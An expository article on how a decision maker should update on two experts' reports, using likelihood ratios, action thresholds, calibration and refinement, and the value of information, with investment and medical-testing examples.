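# Bayesian updating from two experts' recommendations: when reports are informative and when they are not

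## What does a decision maker need to know before acting on an expert's report?

Bayesian updating from experts' recommendations is a problem in decision theory and epistemology. A person has to choose an action, but the right choice depends on a fact she doesn't know. She starts with a belief about how likely that fact is, then hears from people who know more than she does. She has to work out how much their reports should change her belief, and whether that is enough to change her choice. A patient with two surgeons' opinions about an operation faces this problem, as does an investor whose advisers disagree. The updating is called Bayesian because it uses Bayes' theorem, the rule of probability theory for revising a belief on new information.

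Winkler's *The Consensus of Subjective Probability Distributions* (1968) describes a decision maker who knows little about a quantity and must combine several experts' probability distributions for it into one. The problem took its modern form in the 1970s. Morris's *Decision Analysis Expert Use* (1974) offered what he called the first theory of the problem wholly consistent with the Bayesian view of probability. According to Valsecchi's *Learning from Experts* (2018), Morris's central idea is that consulting an expert is like performing an experiment. The decision maker does not know the result in advance and treats it as data when it arrives. Morris's sequel, *Combining Expert Judgments* (1977), added a multiplicative rule for pooling several experts' judgments.

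Two literatures have developed since, and Valsecchi finds their results very poorly connected. Economists mostly use game theory and study experts who have a stake in what the listener does. Decision analysts set motives aside and treat the expert as a source of data whose quality the listener must judge. Both approaches require the probability of each possible report if the fact is one way and if it is the other. If the decision maker knows these probabilities for all the experts jointly, the problem reduces, at least in principle, to Bayesian inference, as *Algorithmic Expert Aggregation* (2026) observes. Decision makers often don't know these joint probabilities.

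### One project, two experts

Suppose an investor is deciding whether to invest in a project. The project has two possible *states*, good and bad. Her *prior*, the probability she assigns to the project being good before she hears from anyone, is 0.4. If she invests, she gains 100 when the project is good and loses 150 when it is bad. If she stays out, she gets 0. Two experts, A and B, have looked at the project, and each will give a one-word *report*, "for" or "against".

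What she needs to know about each expert is his *reporting distribution*: the probability of each report he might give, conditional on each state.

| Report | If the project is good | If the project is bad | Likelihood ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| A says "for" | 0.8 | 0.4 | 2 |
| A says "against" | 0.2 | 0.6 | 1/3 |
| B says "for" | 0.6 | 0.3 | 2 |
| B says "against" | 0.4 | 0.7 | 4/7 |

The last column divides the first number by the second to give the *likelihood ratio*, which measures how much more probable the report is in the good state than in the bad one. In medicine, a test's sensitivity is the share of sick patients who test positive, and its specificity is the share of healthy patients who test negative. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Bayes' Theorem* (2003) gives the likelihood ratio of a positive result as sensitivity divided by one minus specificity. Expert A has a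 sensitivity of 0.8 and a specificity of 0.6, so the ratio is 0.8/0.4, or 2.

Bayes' rule follows in two lines. Take any report $r$. There are two ways to build up the probability that the project is good *and* the expert gives that report: start from the state and ask how probable the report is, or start from the report and ask how probable the state is. The two must agree:

$$P(\text{good}\mid r)\,P(r)=P(r\mid \text{good})\,P(\text{good})$$

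The same equation holds with "bad" in place of "good". Dividing the first by the second removes $P(r)$, the overall probability of hearing the report, and leaves

$$\frac{P(\text{good}\mid r)}{P(\text{bad}\mid r)}=\frac{P(\text{good})}{P(\text{bad})}\times\frac{P(r\mid \text{good})}{P(r\mid \text{bad})}$$

The fraction on the left is the *posterior odds*, the investor's odds after hearing the report. She gets these odds by multiplying the first fraction on the right, her *prior odds*, by the second, the likelihood ratio of the report. Odds are the probability of a state divided by the probability of its alternative. Dividing the odds by one plus the odds gives the probability of the state.

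Her prior of 0.4 is odds of 0.4/0.6, or 2/3. If A says "for", she multiplies these odds by 2 and gets 4/3, which is a *posterior* probability of 0.571. If A says "against", she multiplies them by 1/3 and gets 2/9, a posterior of 0.182. She can check this by counting cases. Of 100 projects like this one, 40 are good and 60 are bad. A says "for" to 32 of the good ones and 24 of the bad ones, so 32 of the 56 projects he favors are good, or 0.571. He says "against" to the other 8 good ones and 36 bad ones, so 8 of the 44 he opposes are good, or 0.182.

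B's "for" moves the investor as far as A's, although B says it less often for both good and bad projects, because only the likelihood ratio matters and theirs is the same. An expert who endorsed 8% of good projects and 4% of bad ones would move the investor just as far when he said "for". The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Inductive Logic* points out that someone who cannot put a firm number on either likelihood may still be able to put sensible bounds on their ratio, and that those bounds are enough to reason with. B's "against" is weaker evidence that a project is bad than A's, because B withholds his endorsement from 40% of good projects.

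### The action threshold

A posterior does not yet settle what to do. Let $p$ be the investor's probability that the project is good, $g$ her gain from investing in a good project and $l$ her loss from investing in a bad one. Investing has an expected payoff of $pg-(1-p)l$ and staying out pays 0, so she should invest when

$$pg>(1-p)l,\qquad\text{that is, when}\qquad p>\frac{l}{g+l}$$

The right-hand side is the *action threshold*. With a gain of 100 and a loss of 150, it is 150/250, or 0.6. Equivalently, she needs odds above $l/g$, here 1.5. Multiplying the gain and loss by the same positive number doesn't change the threshold, at least for someone who cares only about expected payoff, so a gain of 10 and a loss of 15 would also give 0.6. The example decision in *Algorithmic Expert Aggregation* pays 1 if an event happens and −1 if it does not, so the threshold is one half.

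Medicine has used this reasoning since Pauker and Kassirer published *The threshold approach to clinical decision making* (1980), about when a doctor who is unsure of the diagnosis should treat, test further or hold off. *The threshold model revisited* (Djulbegovic, Hozo and colleagues, 2018) restates the derivation for the choice between treating and not treating. There are four outcomes, since the patient may or may not have the disease and may or may not get the treatment. The benefit is the difference treatment makes to a patient who has the disease, and the harm is the difference it makes to one who does not. The threshold is 1/(1 + benefit/harm), which equals $l/(g+l)$ when $g$ is the benefit and $l$ is the harm. The same formula applies when staying out has a payoff other than 0, because $g$ and $l$ are then differences between acting and not acting, one for each state. The four payoffs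 therefore reduce to a single number, the threshold, and *Characterizing Decision-Analysis Performances of Risk Prediction Models Using ADAPT Curves* carries out the whole analysis from that number alone.

The formula works only if the payoffs stay the same whatever the value of $p$. Djulbegovic and colleagues argue that a very common class of clinical problems does not meet this condition, because the outcomes of the disease are part of its definition. For example, when a recurrent blood clot is both the diagnosis and the event that treatment was meant to prevent, the formula counts it twice, once in the probability and again in the payoff. The investor would make a similar mistake if she reduced her gain of 100 because she doubted the project, since $p$ already includes that doubt.

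At her prior of 0.4 the investor stays out. A's "for" takes her to 0.571, which is close to 0.6 and still below it.

### Why "right 70% of the time" is not enough

People usually describe an expert's reliability with one figure, such as "A is right 70% of the time". The investor generally can't use 0.7 as her new probability or put it directly into Bayes' rule. She needs to know separately how often A is right when the investment is good and how often A is right when it is bad. The 70% is an average of these two rates, weighted by the shares of good and bad investments in someone else's sample.

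Grunau and Linn (2018), in *Detection and Diagnostic Overall Accuracy Measures of Medical Tests*, calculate a test's overall accuracy, the share of its results that are correct, as sensitivity times the share of sick people plus specificity times the share of healthy people. In one of their examples, the exercise electrocardiogram tests for coronary disease with a sensitivity of about 60% and a specificity of about 91%. It is right for 89% of patients when 5% of them have the disease, and for 63% when 90% have it. Expert A's accuracy also varies with the share of good projects. He is right about 70% of projects when half of them are good, and about 68% when 40% are. Grunau and Linn recommend recalculating accuracy for the population at hand, which does give a fairer score. But they also call sensitivity and specificity unimportant for clinicians, which is hard to reconcile with their formula,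 since it uses both. A doctor needs both rates to update on one patient's result.

The table below shows the problem with merging them. All four experts are right about exactly 70% of projects in a sample that is half good and half bad. The last two columns show what an investor with a prior of 0.4 would believe after hearing from each expert.

| Expert | "For" if good | "For" if bad | Posterior after "for" | Posterior after "against" |
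|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hard to please | 0.5 | 0.1 | 0.769 | 0.270 |
| Symmetric | 0.7 | 0.3 | 0.609 | 0.222 |
| A | 0.8 | 0.4 | 0.571 | 0.182 |
| Easy to please | 0.95 | 0.55 | 0.535 | 0.069 |

With a threshold of 0.6, she should invest if either of the first two experts recommends it and ignore the same recommendation from the others. She learns little when the easy-to-please expert approves, but his disapproval is close to decisive.

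A single reliability figure is enough when the expert is symmetric, meaning equally likely to be right in both states. *Bayesian Decision-Makers Reaching Consensus Using Expert Information* (Garisch) gives the example of a sonic test of whether bedrock lies 40 or 50 feet down. The test is "70% reliable", which Garisch takes to mean that it has a 0.7 chance of being right and a 0.3 chance of being wrong at either depth. If the engineer initially considers the two depths equally likely, her posterior for the depth the test indicates is also 0.7. This special case probably explains much of the temptation to use the reliability figure as the posterior. Garisch argues that assuming symmetry loses no generality, because only the ratio of the likelihoods matters and any pair can be rescaled to sum to one. That is true for one report at a time, but A's two possible reports need different figures.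 His "for" carries the same weight as a report from a symmetric expert who is right two times in three, and his "against" the same weight as one from a symmetric expert who is right three times in four.

### Experts who report evidence, a probability or an action

So far, each expert's report has taken one of two values. Real experts give different kinds of reports, and what the decision maker needs to know depends on the kind.

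Some experts report their evidence and leave the conclusion to the decision maker. A geologist, for instance, may show an investor drill samples. The investor then needs to know how probable such samples are in each possible state of the world, which a lay person seldom knows. Forensic scientists try to provide this information by supplying the likelihood ratio themselves. Robertson and Vignaux, for example, would have the expert tell the court by what factor his evidence multiplies the odds, whatever the odds were before.

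Lund and Iyer (2022), in *Bayesian Reasoning and Evidence Communication*, object that this is not Bayes' rule. The rule connects one person's prior, likelihood ratio and posterior, while the court's procedure multiplies the juror's prior odds by the analyst's ratio. To the juror, the analyst's number is a new observation, and she has to ask how likely he was to report it in each state. They work through a burglary case in which the question is whether glass on a suspect's clothing came from a broken window. The juror guesses that the logarithm of the analyst's ratio would centre on 5 if it did and on −5 if it did not, but she is very unsure of both guesses because she has never seen his method tested. On those assumptions, her own likelihood ratio never rises above 2, however extreme the analyst's figure. A record of the ratios he has produced in trials where a third party knew the truth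 would influence her more. A juror who has no idea how laser mass spectrometry works could still make good use of the news that its practitioners made no false matches in 100 blind tests.

The two camps agree in practice when the listener has good grounds to think the expert's likelihood ratios are accurate, because her own ratio then equals his. They still differ when she has no such grounds, or when two experts give different ratios for the same piece of glass. In the second case, multiplying her prior odds by each ratio separately yields two different posteriors, and she has no way to choose between them.

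Other experts report a probability. Morris's approach covers them directly, and Valsecchi describes the thought experiment behind it. The decision maker imagines that an honest clairvoyant has told her the event will happen, and asks what she would then expect the expert to announce. She does the same for the case where it will not happen, and the two answers give her the likelihood ratio. She can take a shortcut if the expert is a Bayesian and she knows his prior. In *Robust Aggregation of Calibrated Forecasts* (2026), each expert's forecast is his posterior after a private signal, so anyone who knows the prior can divide the posterior odds by the prior odds to get the likelihood ratio. An expert who began at 0.4 and now announces 0.571 has moved from odds of 2/3 to odds of 4/3, so his evidence has a likelihood ratio of 2. If he had begun at 0.5, the same evidence would have led him to announce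 0.667, and an investor who wrongly assumed he began at 0.4 would calculate a ratio of 3.

Some experts, like A and B, name only an action. When A says "for", his answer depends on what he found, what he believed beforehand and how much he minds a loss, and the investor can't separate these. She can still update on his answer. Lund and Iyer point out that a Bayesian listener can use a number, a verbal opinion, a flat conclusion or even arbitrary units, provided she knows how often the expert gives each report in each state. For A, those frequencies are 0.8 and 0.4, as long as he still judges projects as he did when they were recorded. If a bad year made him more afraid of losses, he would say "for" less often to both good and bad projects, and she would need new figures.

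## When does an expert's report carry any information?

An expert is *uninformative* exactly when his reporting distribution is the same in every state. Nothing he says can change the investor's mind, and she can identify him as uninformative before he speaks. For example, if he says "for" as often about bad projects as about good ones, his "for" gives her no reason to think this project is good.

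To prove it, suppose first that he gives each report equally often in both states. Every likelihood ratio is then 1, so her posterior equals her prior. Conversely, if none of his reports would change her odds, then by Bayes' rule every likelihood ratio is 1, so he gives each report equally often in both states. This second half assumes that her prior is not 0 or 1, because no report could change such a prior. The proof doesn't depend on her payoffs.

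An expert cannot have just one informative report. The probabilities of his reports add up to 1 in each state, so if he gives one report more often when the project is good, he must give some other report less often then. For an expert with two possible reports, we therefore only need to compare how often he says "for" in each state. Medical statisticians call the difference between these two rates the Youden index, and write it as sensitivity plus specificity minus 1. It is 0.4 for expert A and 0.3 for expert B. *Sensitivity, Specificity, and Predictive Values* explains that a test provides no overall information when its index is zero.

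### Accuracy and information

The investor may learn nothing from an expert who is right more than half the time and a great deal from one who is nearly always wrong. The table compares A with three other experts in a market where 40% of projects are good.

| Expert | "For" if good | "For" if bad | Reports that are right | Posterior after "for" | Posterior after "against" |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
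| A | 0.8 | 0.4 | 68% | 0.571 | 0.182 |
| Enthusiast | 0.9 | 0.9 | 42% | 0.4 | 0.4 |
| Pessimist | 0 | 0 | 60% | (never says it) | 0.4 |
| Contrarian | 0.1 | 0.9 | 10% | 0.069 | 0.857 |

The pessimist, who calls every project bad, is right about 60% of projects only because 60% of projects are bad. If 90% were bad, he would be right 90% of the time, and the investor would still learn nothing from him. The enthusiast varies his answer, but not according to whether the project is good. An adviser who earns a commission on every deal might deliberately do the same.

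The contrarian's "against" is nine times as likely for a good project as for a bad one, so it raises the investor's odds from 2/3 to 6, a posterior of 0.857. If she reads his "against" as "for" and his "for" as "against", he becomes a symmetric expert who is right nine times in ten. In *On the Monotonicity of Information Measures*, Cheng and Kim (2024) require that a measure of information stay the same when an expert's signals are relabeled, since relabeling doesn't change how informative they are. Garisch notes that an expert who is more likely to be wrong than right can still provide a significant amount of information.

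Silveira, Rocha and colleagues (2025), in *From blue November to broader diagnosis*, call a medical test useless if its Youden index is below zero. By that rule the contrarian, with an index of −0.8, is useless. The rule makes sense for a doctor who takes every positive result as a sign of disease, but it is wrong for anyone who knows the test's record and can interpret its results in reverse.

The investor has to know that the expert is a contrarian to learn from his report. Suppose she thinks he is equally likely to be right 90% of the time or wrong 90% of the time, whether the project is good or bad. She then expects him to report "for" with probability 0.5 in either state, so his report is uninformative to her until she finds out which type he is.

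### Reports of unequal strength

Before she hears A, the investor can work out that he will say "for" with probability 0.56, which would raise her probability by 0.171, and "against" with probability 0.44, which would lower it by 0.218. The expected rise and the expected fall must be equal (both are 0.096) because the average of her possible posteriors, weighted by how likely she is to reach each one, is always her prior. The rarer of two reports therefore changes her probability more.

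The blood test for prostate cancer is an extreme case. Silveira and colleagues use a cut-off of 10.1 nanograms per milliliter, at which the test is positive for 0.9% of men with cancer and 0.3% of men without. For a man whose initial probability of cancer is 50%, a positive result raises it to 75%. A negative result, which he is almost certain to get, lowers it to 49.8%. The test is informative by the definition above, but the result will hardly ever change his probability of cancer by much.

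With more than two states, an expert's report can help distinguish some states but not others. Suppose the investor's bad projects are either overpriced or fraudulent, and she consults an accountant who checks the books but has no view on price.

| State | Prior | Accountant says "for" | Posterior after "for" | Posterior after "against" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Good | 0.4 | 0.9 | 0.474 | 0.167 |
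| Overpriced | 0.4 | 0.9 | 0.474 | 0.167 |
| Fraudulent | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.053 | 0.667 |

Whatever the expert says, the project remains as likely to be good as overpriced. His "for" raises both probabilities, but only by making fraud less likely.

A report in this setting has a likelihood ratio for each pair of states, so Pomatto, Strack and Tamuz (2018), in *The Cost of Information*, measure information separately for each pair. For each ordered pair, they take the average logarithm of the likelihood ratio when the first state is true. The accountant scores about 1.15 (in natural logarithms) for good against fraudulent and 0 for good against overpriced. An expert is completely uninformative only if he scores 0 on every pair.

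### Calibration and refinement

Forecasters who report probabilities are often judged by their *calibration*. A forecaster is calibrated if, among the projects to which he assigns any given probability, that share turn out to be good. Suppose he announces 0.4 for every project in a market where 40% are good. He is perfectly calibrated, but he makes the same announcement whether a project is good or bad, so its likelihood ratio is 1. DeGroot and Fienberg (1983), in *Comparing Probability Forecasters*, describe such a forecaster as "well-calibrated but clearly useless". DeGroot (1987), in *A Bayesian View of Assessing Uncertainty and Comparing Expert Opinion*, describes him as someone who repeats your own prior back to you.

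What he lacks is *refinement*, the ability to sort cases into groups that differ from each other. Foster and Hart (2022), in *Calibeating*, separate the two qualities with a town where it rains every other day. Let $c_s$ be the forecast on day $s$, let $a_s$ be 1 if it rains that day and 0 if it doesn't, and let $\bar a(c_s)$ be the share of rainy days among all the days with that same forecast. The Brier score, a standard measure of forecasting error, then splits in two:

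$$\underbrace{\frac{1}{t}\sum_{s=1}^{t}(c_s-a_s)^2}_{\text{Brier score}}=\underbrace{\frac{1}{t}\sum_{s=1}^{t}(c_s-\bar a(c_s))^2}_{\text{calibration score}}+\underbrace{\frac{1}{t}\sum_{s=1}^{t}(a_s-\bar a(c_s))^2}_{\text{refinement score}}$$

Lower is better for all three.

| Forecast on rainy days | Forecast on dry days | Calibration score | Refinement score | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
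| 100% | 0% | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 50% | 50% | 0 | 1/4 | 1/4 |
| 75% | 25% | 1/16 | 0 | 1/16 |

The forecaster in the last row is badly calibrated, but anyone who has seen his record knows that his "75%" means certain rain. A listener who knows the reporting distribution can correct bad calibration but not bad refinement, because the forecaster has given the same forecast for days with different chances of rain and she can't tell which are which. Calibration still matters to people who take forecasts at face value. It is poor evidence of expertise, though, since Foster and Vohra showed in 1998 that a forecaster who knows nothing about the weather can guarantee good long-run calibration, whatever the weather does.

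DeGroot and Fienberg define refinement by comparing forecasters. One calibrated forecaster is at least as refined as another if someone could imitate the second by taking the first one's forecasts and adding random noise. DeGroot compares this to passing the forecasts through a noisy channel. For experts who aren't calibrated, the corresponding condition uses their reporting distributions. Let $f_1(x\mid\theta)$ be the probability that the first expert reports $x$ in state $\theta$, and $f_2(y\mid\theta)$ the probability that the second reports $y$. The first is at least as good if there are probabilities $h(y\mid x)$, the same in every state, such that

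$$\sum_x h(y\mid x)\,f_1(x\mid\theta)=f_2(y\mid\theta)\qquad\text{for every } y \text{ and } \theta$$

The contrarian passes this test against A. Suppose an assistant announces "for" with probability 0.85 when the contrarian says "against", and with probability 0.35 when he says "for". The assistant then says "for" with probability 0.9 × 0.85 + 0.1 × 0.35 = 0.8 for good projects and 0.1 × 0.85 + 0.9 × 0.35 = 0.4 for bad ones. These are A's rates, so an investor who can hear the contrarian could add noise to his report to produce one with the same statistical properties as A's. Such a report is called a *garbling* of the original.

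For many pairs of experts, neither one's reports are a garbling of the other's. For example, the hard-to-please expert of the previous section is better at picking out good projects, and the easy-to-please one is better at picking out bad ones. Which expert she should prefer depends on the decision she faces. A single score will rank them, but a different score may reverse the ranking. *Proper Calibeating* (Foster and Hart, 2026) shows that the split into calibration and refinement holds for every proper scoring rule, that is, every rule under which a forecaster expects to do best by announcing his true probability. It also gives two perfectly calibrated series of forecasts where one does at least as well as the other on refinement under the Brier score but worse under another proper rule.

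DeGroot adds that the best experts are those whose predictions you are most uncertain about in advance, but this holds only for calibrated experts. If someone tosses a coin to choose between "for" and "against", his reports are as unpredictable as possible but carry no information.

### Taking a record to a new case

Advisers like to quote a hit rate, the share of projects they favored that turned out well. Medicine calls the same figure the positive predictive value. Piccione and Rubinstein, in *Failing to correctly aggregate signals*, set out how it relates to the reporting distribution. If $s$ is the share of good projects in the population and $\phi$ is the hit rate,

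$$\frac{\phi}{1-\phi}=\frac{s}{1-s}\times\frac{P(\text{for}\mid\text{good})}{P(\text{for}\mid\text{bad})}$$

This is Bayes' rule with the population's share of good projects as the prior. An investor whose project comes from the same population, and who has no other information about it, can use the hit rate as her posterior. Anyone else has to divide the odds on the left by $s/(1-s)$ to remove the effect of the population's share. If 90% of an adviser's picks succeed in a market where 90% of all projects succeed, the likelihood ratio is 1.

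A's hit rate is 57% in the investor's market. If he judged projects in the same way elsewhere, it would be 82% where 70% of projects are good and 18% where 10% are. Silveira and colleagues give a medical example, an HIV test with a sensitivity of 99.7% and a specificity of 98.5%. In the general population, where 0.24% of people have the virus, about 14% of those who test positive have it. Among people in Brazil who inject drugs, where the prevalence is 23.1%, about 95% of those who test positive have it.

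The reporting distribution carries over from one population to another only if the expert behaves the same way in both. Evans, Birdwell and Wolfe (2013) tested this in *If You Don't Find It Often, You Often Don't Find It*, using 100 mammograms, half of which showed cancer. Over nine months, they slipped the images into the ordinary work of 14 radiologists, where about 1% of cases were cancers. Six of the radiologists later read the same 100 images in a laboratory session, where half the cases were cancers. The radiologists missed 30% of the cancers in the clinic and 12% in the laboratory. They raised false alarms on 20% of the healthy cases in the clinic and 27% in the laboratory, a difference that could be due to chance.

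These rates imply that an alarm multiplied the odds of cancer by 3.5 in the clinic and 3.3 in the laboratory, so it meant much the same in both. An all-clear multiplied them by 0.38 in the clinic and 0.16 in the laboratory, so a patient who relied on the laboratory figures would be too reassured by an all-clear. Evans and colleagues acknowledge that the two settings differed in more than the share of cancers, but the pattern fits other research. *The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect* (Caruso, Fox and colleagues, 2026) reports that studies consistently find that people searching for rare targets demand more evidence before reporting one, while their ability to tell targets from other things changes much less. But *Effects of prevalence and feedback in the identification of blast cells* notes that rarity makes people either stricter or more lenient, depending on whether they learn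 after each case if they were right.

An expert's reporting distribution can change with the mix of cases, even when the expert doesn't change. The accountant says "for" to two thirds of bad projects when a third of them are frauds, but to only 55% when half of them are. *The spectrum effect in tests for risk prediction, screening, and diagnosis* reports a similar effect for an exercise test for coronary disease, where a positive result had a likelihood ratio of 17.0 in patients with lower blood pressure and 3.8 in those with higher blood pressure. Keeping separate figures for each kind of case solves this problem but requires a longer record.

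To estimate a reporting distribution, the investor needs past projects whose true state she knows and the expert's report on each. She counts how often he said "for" among the good projects and among the bad ones. The two groups can be any size, as Silveira and colleagues point out for sick and healthy patients, whereas a predictive value is valid only if the sample has the same mix as the population. She could therefore use fifty good and fifty bad projects even in a market where good ones are rare.

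Lund and Iyer show how the length of an expert's record affects how informative his report is. In their example, a juror hears a forensic expert declare a match. At first she assumes only that he declares matches more often when they are real than when they are false, and treats all pairs of rates consistent with that as equally likely. On average, she then expects him to declare a match in 2/3 of real cases and 1/3 of false ones, so his declaration has a likelihood ratio of 2. As she sees more tests in which he declares a match in 95% of real cases and 5% of false ones, the ratio approaches 19. If she instead treated all pairs of rates as equally likely, without assuming that he does better than chance, her ratio would start at 1, and her estimate of each rate after $k$ declarations in $n$ tests would be $(k+1)/(n+2)$. With the same 95% and 5% record, her ratio would be 10 after 20 tests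 of each kind and 16 after 100 of each.

The rarer a report is, the longer the record needed to judge how informative it is. At the high cut-off for the prostate test, a study of 500 men would find only about three positive results even if half the men had cancer. Silveira and colleagues calculate that, with so few positives, the uncertainty around the 75% figure would cover the whole range of probabilities.

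The investor's own records may also be misleading, because she seldom learns what became of projects she turned down. If A said "against" to a good project and nobody built it, her records may list it as bad or omit it. Either way, A's rate of endorsing good projects will look higher than it is. *Estimates of sensitivity and specificity can be biased* describes a comparable problem in a screening trial that counts some diseased participants as healthy. In one design, the test's observed sensitivity is 14% above its true value.

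## When does an informative report change what should be done?

An informative report changes the investor's beliefs, but it is worth something to her only if it might change her choice. The *value of a report* is her expected payoff if she chooses after hearing it, minus her expected payoff if she chooses without it.

At her prior of 0.4 she would stay out and get 0. Suppose she follows A's advice instead. There is a 0.4 × 0.8 = 0.32 chance that the project is good and A endorses it, and she gains 100. There is a 0.6 × 0.4 = 0.24 chance that it is bad and he endorses it anyway, and she loses 150. Her expected payoff is 32 − 36 = −4, so she should ignore him, and his report is worth 0. For B the sum is 24 − 27 = −3, with the same result. Both experts are informative and each is worth nothing alone, because a "for" from either lifts her only to 0.571, short of the threshold of 0.6. (Hearing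 both is a different matter, which depends on how their reports combine.)

She now consults E, the hard-to-please expert from the first section. He endorses half of good projects and a tenth of bad ones. Following him yields 20 − 9 = 11, so his report is worth 11.

For any expert with two reports, let $s$ be the probability that he says "for" when the project is good and $f$ the probability that he says it when the project is bad, with $s$ at least as large as $f$. The value of his report is

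$$\max\{0,\;p\,s\,g-(1-p)\,f\,l\}\qquad\text{if she would otherwise stay out,}$$

$$\max\{0,\;(1-p)(1-f)\,l-p\,(1-s)\,g\}\qquad\text{if she would otherwise invest.}$$

In the upper formula, the value of his advice is the gain from good projects he persuades her to take, minus the loss from bad ones he persuades her to take. In the lower formula, it is the loss she avoids on bad projects he persuades her to reject, minus the gain she misses on good ones.

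De Lara and Gossner (2022), in *Payoffs-Beliefs Duality and the Value of Information*, prove that, for any number of states and actions, a report is worth nothing exactly when some action that is best at the prior is still best after every report she might hear. If her prior were 3/7, A's "for" would take her exactly to the threshold of 0.6, where investing and staying out are equally good, so she would gain nothing by hearing it. She would also gain nothing from A's "for" at a prior of 0.9, because it would only make her 95% sure of a project she was going to invest in anyway.

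### The range of priors in which an expert matters

An investor who would otherwise stay out needs a "for" strong enough to lift her over the threshold, and one who would otherwise invest needs an "against" strong enough to bring her below it. In odds, the threshold is $l/g$, so an expert matters when

$$\frac{l/g}{\text{likelihood ratio of “for”}}\;<\;\text{prior odds}\;<\;\frac{l/g}{\text{likelihood ratio of “against”}}$$

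For A, the limits are odds of 1.5/2 = 0.75 and 1.5/(1/3) = 4.5, or probabilities of about 0.43 and 0.82. B has the same lower limit, but his upper limit is 1.5/(4/7) = 2.625, or a probability of 0.72, because his "against" is weaker evidence. E's range is 0.23 to 0.73. The table gives the value of each expert at several priors, with an expert who is always right for comparison.

| Prior | Choice without a report | A | B | E | Perfect expert |
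|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | Stay out | 0 | 0 | 4.5 | 30 |
| 0.4 | Stay out | 0 | 0 | 11 | 40 |
| 0.5 | Stay out | 10 | 7.5 | 17.5 | 50 |
| 0.6 | Either | 24 | 18 | 24 | 60 |
| 0.7 | Invest | 13 | 3.5 | 5.5 | 45 |
| 0.8 | Invest | 2 | 0 | 0 | 30 |
| 0.9 | Invest | 0 | 0 | 0 | 15 |

Every expert is most valuable when her prior is 0.6, where she is undecided. At that prior, an expert's value is 60 times his Youden index, which is 0.4 for A and E and 0.3 for B. The index is therefore the share of a perfect expert's value that he provides when she is undecided. At other priors the index can be badly misleading, since A and E have the same index but very different values.

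Doctors use the same range to decide whether to order a test. Pauker and Kassirer's *The threshold approach to clinical decision making* calls its lower end the "testing" threshold and its upper end the "test-treatment" threshold. The doctor should neither test nor treat below the range, and should treat without testing above it. *The therapeutic threshold in clinical decision-making for TB* derives both ends from the treatment threshold and the test's two likelihood ratios, as above. Pauker and Kassirer also count the risks of the test itself, which narrow the range. Similarly, if A charged 5 for his opinion, the investor should consult him only at priors between 0.46 and 0.77.

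### More than two actions

The expected payoff of any action is a straight line when plotted against the probability that the project is good. The best action at each probability is the one with the highest line there, so the thresholds divide the probability scale into intervals, one for each action that is ever best. De Lara and Gossner give a two-state example in which three useful actions have expected payoffs of $3(1-p)$, 2 and $5p/2$, where $p$ is the probability of the second state. The thresholds are 1/3 and 4/5. Someone who starts at 1/2 gets no value from a report that is sure to leave her probability between those thresholds, even if the report changes it a lot.

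A report that is useless when the investor has two actions may become useful if she has a third. Suppose she can also fund a small pilot, which gains 40 if the project is good and loses 40 if it is bad. The pilot is her best choice when her probability that the project is good is between 0.5 and about 0.65. A's "for" raises that probability from 0.4 to 0.571, which is within this range, so his report is now worth 0.32 × 40 − 0.24 × 40 = 3.2. B's is worth 2.4. If she could invest any amount, and her best amount rose steadily with her confidence, every informative report would be worth something.

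### Why free information cannot hurt

None of the values in the table is negative. The statistician I. J. Good proved in 1967 that a free report never has negative value for a Bayesian decision maker. His proof answered a puzzle the philosopher A. J. Ayer had raised ten years earlier, about why anyone should prefer a probability based on more evidence if each probability is correct relative to its own evidence. Torsell (2024), in *Janina Hosiasson and the Value of Evidence*, traces the idea further back, to an unpublished note by Frank Ramsey, a 1931 paper by the Polish logician Janina Hosiasson and a 1954 book by L. J. Savage.

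Let $u(a,\theta)$ be the payoff of action $a$ in state $\theta$. Without the report, she picks one action and expects

$$\max_a\sum_\theta P(\theta)\,u(a,\theta)=\max_a\sum_r\sum_\theta P(\theta)\,P(r\mid\theta)\,u(a,\theta)$$

The two sides are equal because the probabilities of the possible reports add up to 1 in each state. With the report, she picks the best action for each posterior. Weighting the results by the probability of each report, and using $P(r)\,P(\theta\mid r)=P(\theta)\,P(r\mid\theta)$, gives

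$$\sum_r\max_a\sum_\theta P(\theta)\,P(r\mid\theta)\,u(a,\theta)$$

The expressions differ only in whether she maximizes before or after adding up over reports. She could take the same action after every report, which would give her the first amount. Choosing the best action for each report gives her at least as much. Ahmed and Salow, in *Don't Look Now*, compare this to a country that wants to maximize its total income, which can't do worse by giving each state the tax regime that suits it best than by imposing one regime on all of them. Torsell says the gain is strictly positive unless exactly the same actions are best after every report, which is slightly too strong. The investor who starts at 3/7 has two best actions after A's "for" and only one after his "against", yet his report is worth 0.

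Free advice can still turn out badly, because the theorem is only about expected payoffs. At a prior of 0.7, A has a 14% chance of talking the investor out of a good project and an 18% chance of talking her out of a bad one.

Skyrms, in *The Value of Knowledge*, spells out what the proof assumes. Getting the information must not change the state. This assumption fails if an investor's expert alerts a rival bidder by asking questions. The investor must also be certain that she will update by Bayes' rule and then choose the best action. If the investor at 0.4 knows that she will follow any endorsement, she expects to lose 4 by listening to A and would do better to avoid him.

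Savage's theory, in which Good worked, also assumes that the state doesn't depend on the act. Newcomb's problem is the standard case where this is in doubt. A man can take an opaque box, or take it together with a transparent box that holds $1,000. A reliable predictor has put $1,000,000 in the opaque box if she expected him to take only that one, and nothing if she expected him to take both. An evidential decision theorist counts his own choice as evidence about what is in the box, so he takes only the opaque one. Skyrms offers him a free look inside, and supposes that the predictor is just as reliable about people who accept. If the man looked, he would take both boxes whatever he saw, because he would know the contents and could add $1,000 to them. Accepting the look is therefore evidence that the box is empty, so he turns it down. The philosopher Wolfgang Schwarz argues that one fault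 lies in how Good's formula weights the possible observations. A man who is sure he will refuse to look and take one box thinks the box is probably full, but he wouldn't expect to find it full if he looked. Causal decision theorists avoid the problem because they hold the probability of the contents fixed whatever the man does. The investor avoids it too, as long as the quality of her project doesn't depend on whether she invests.

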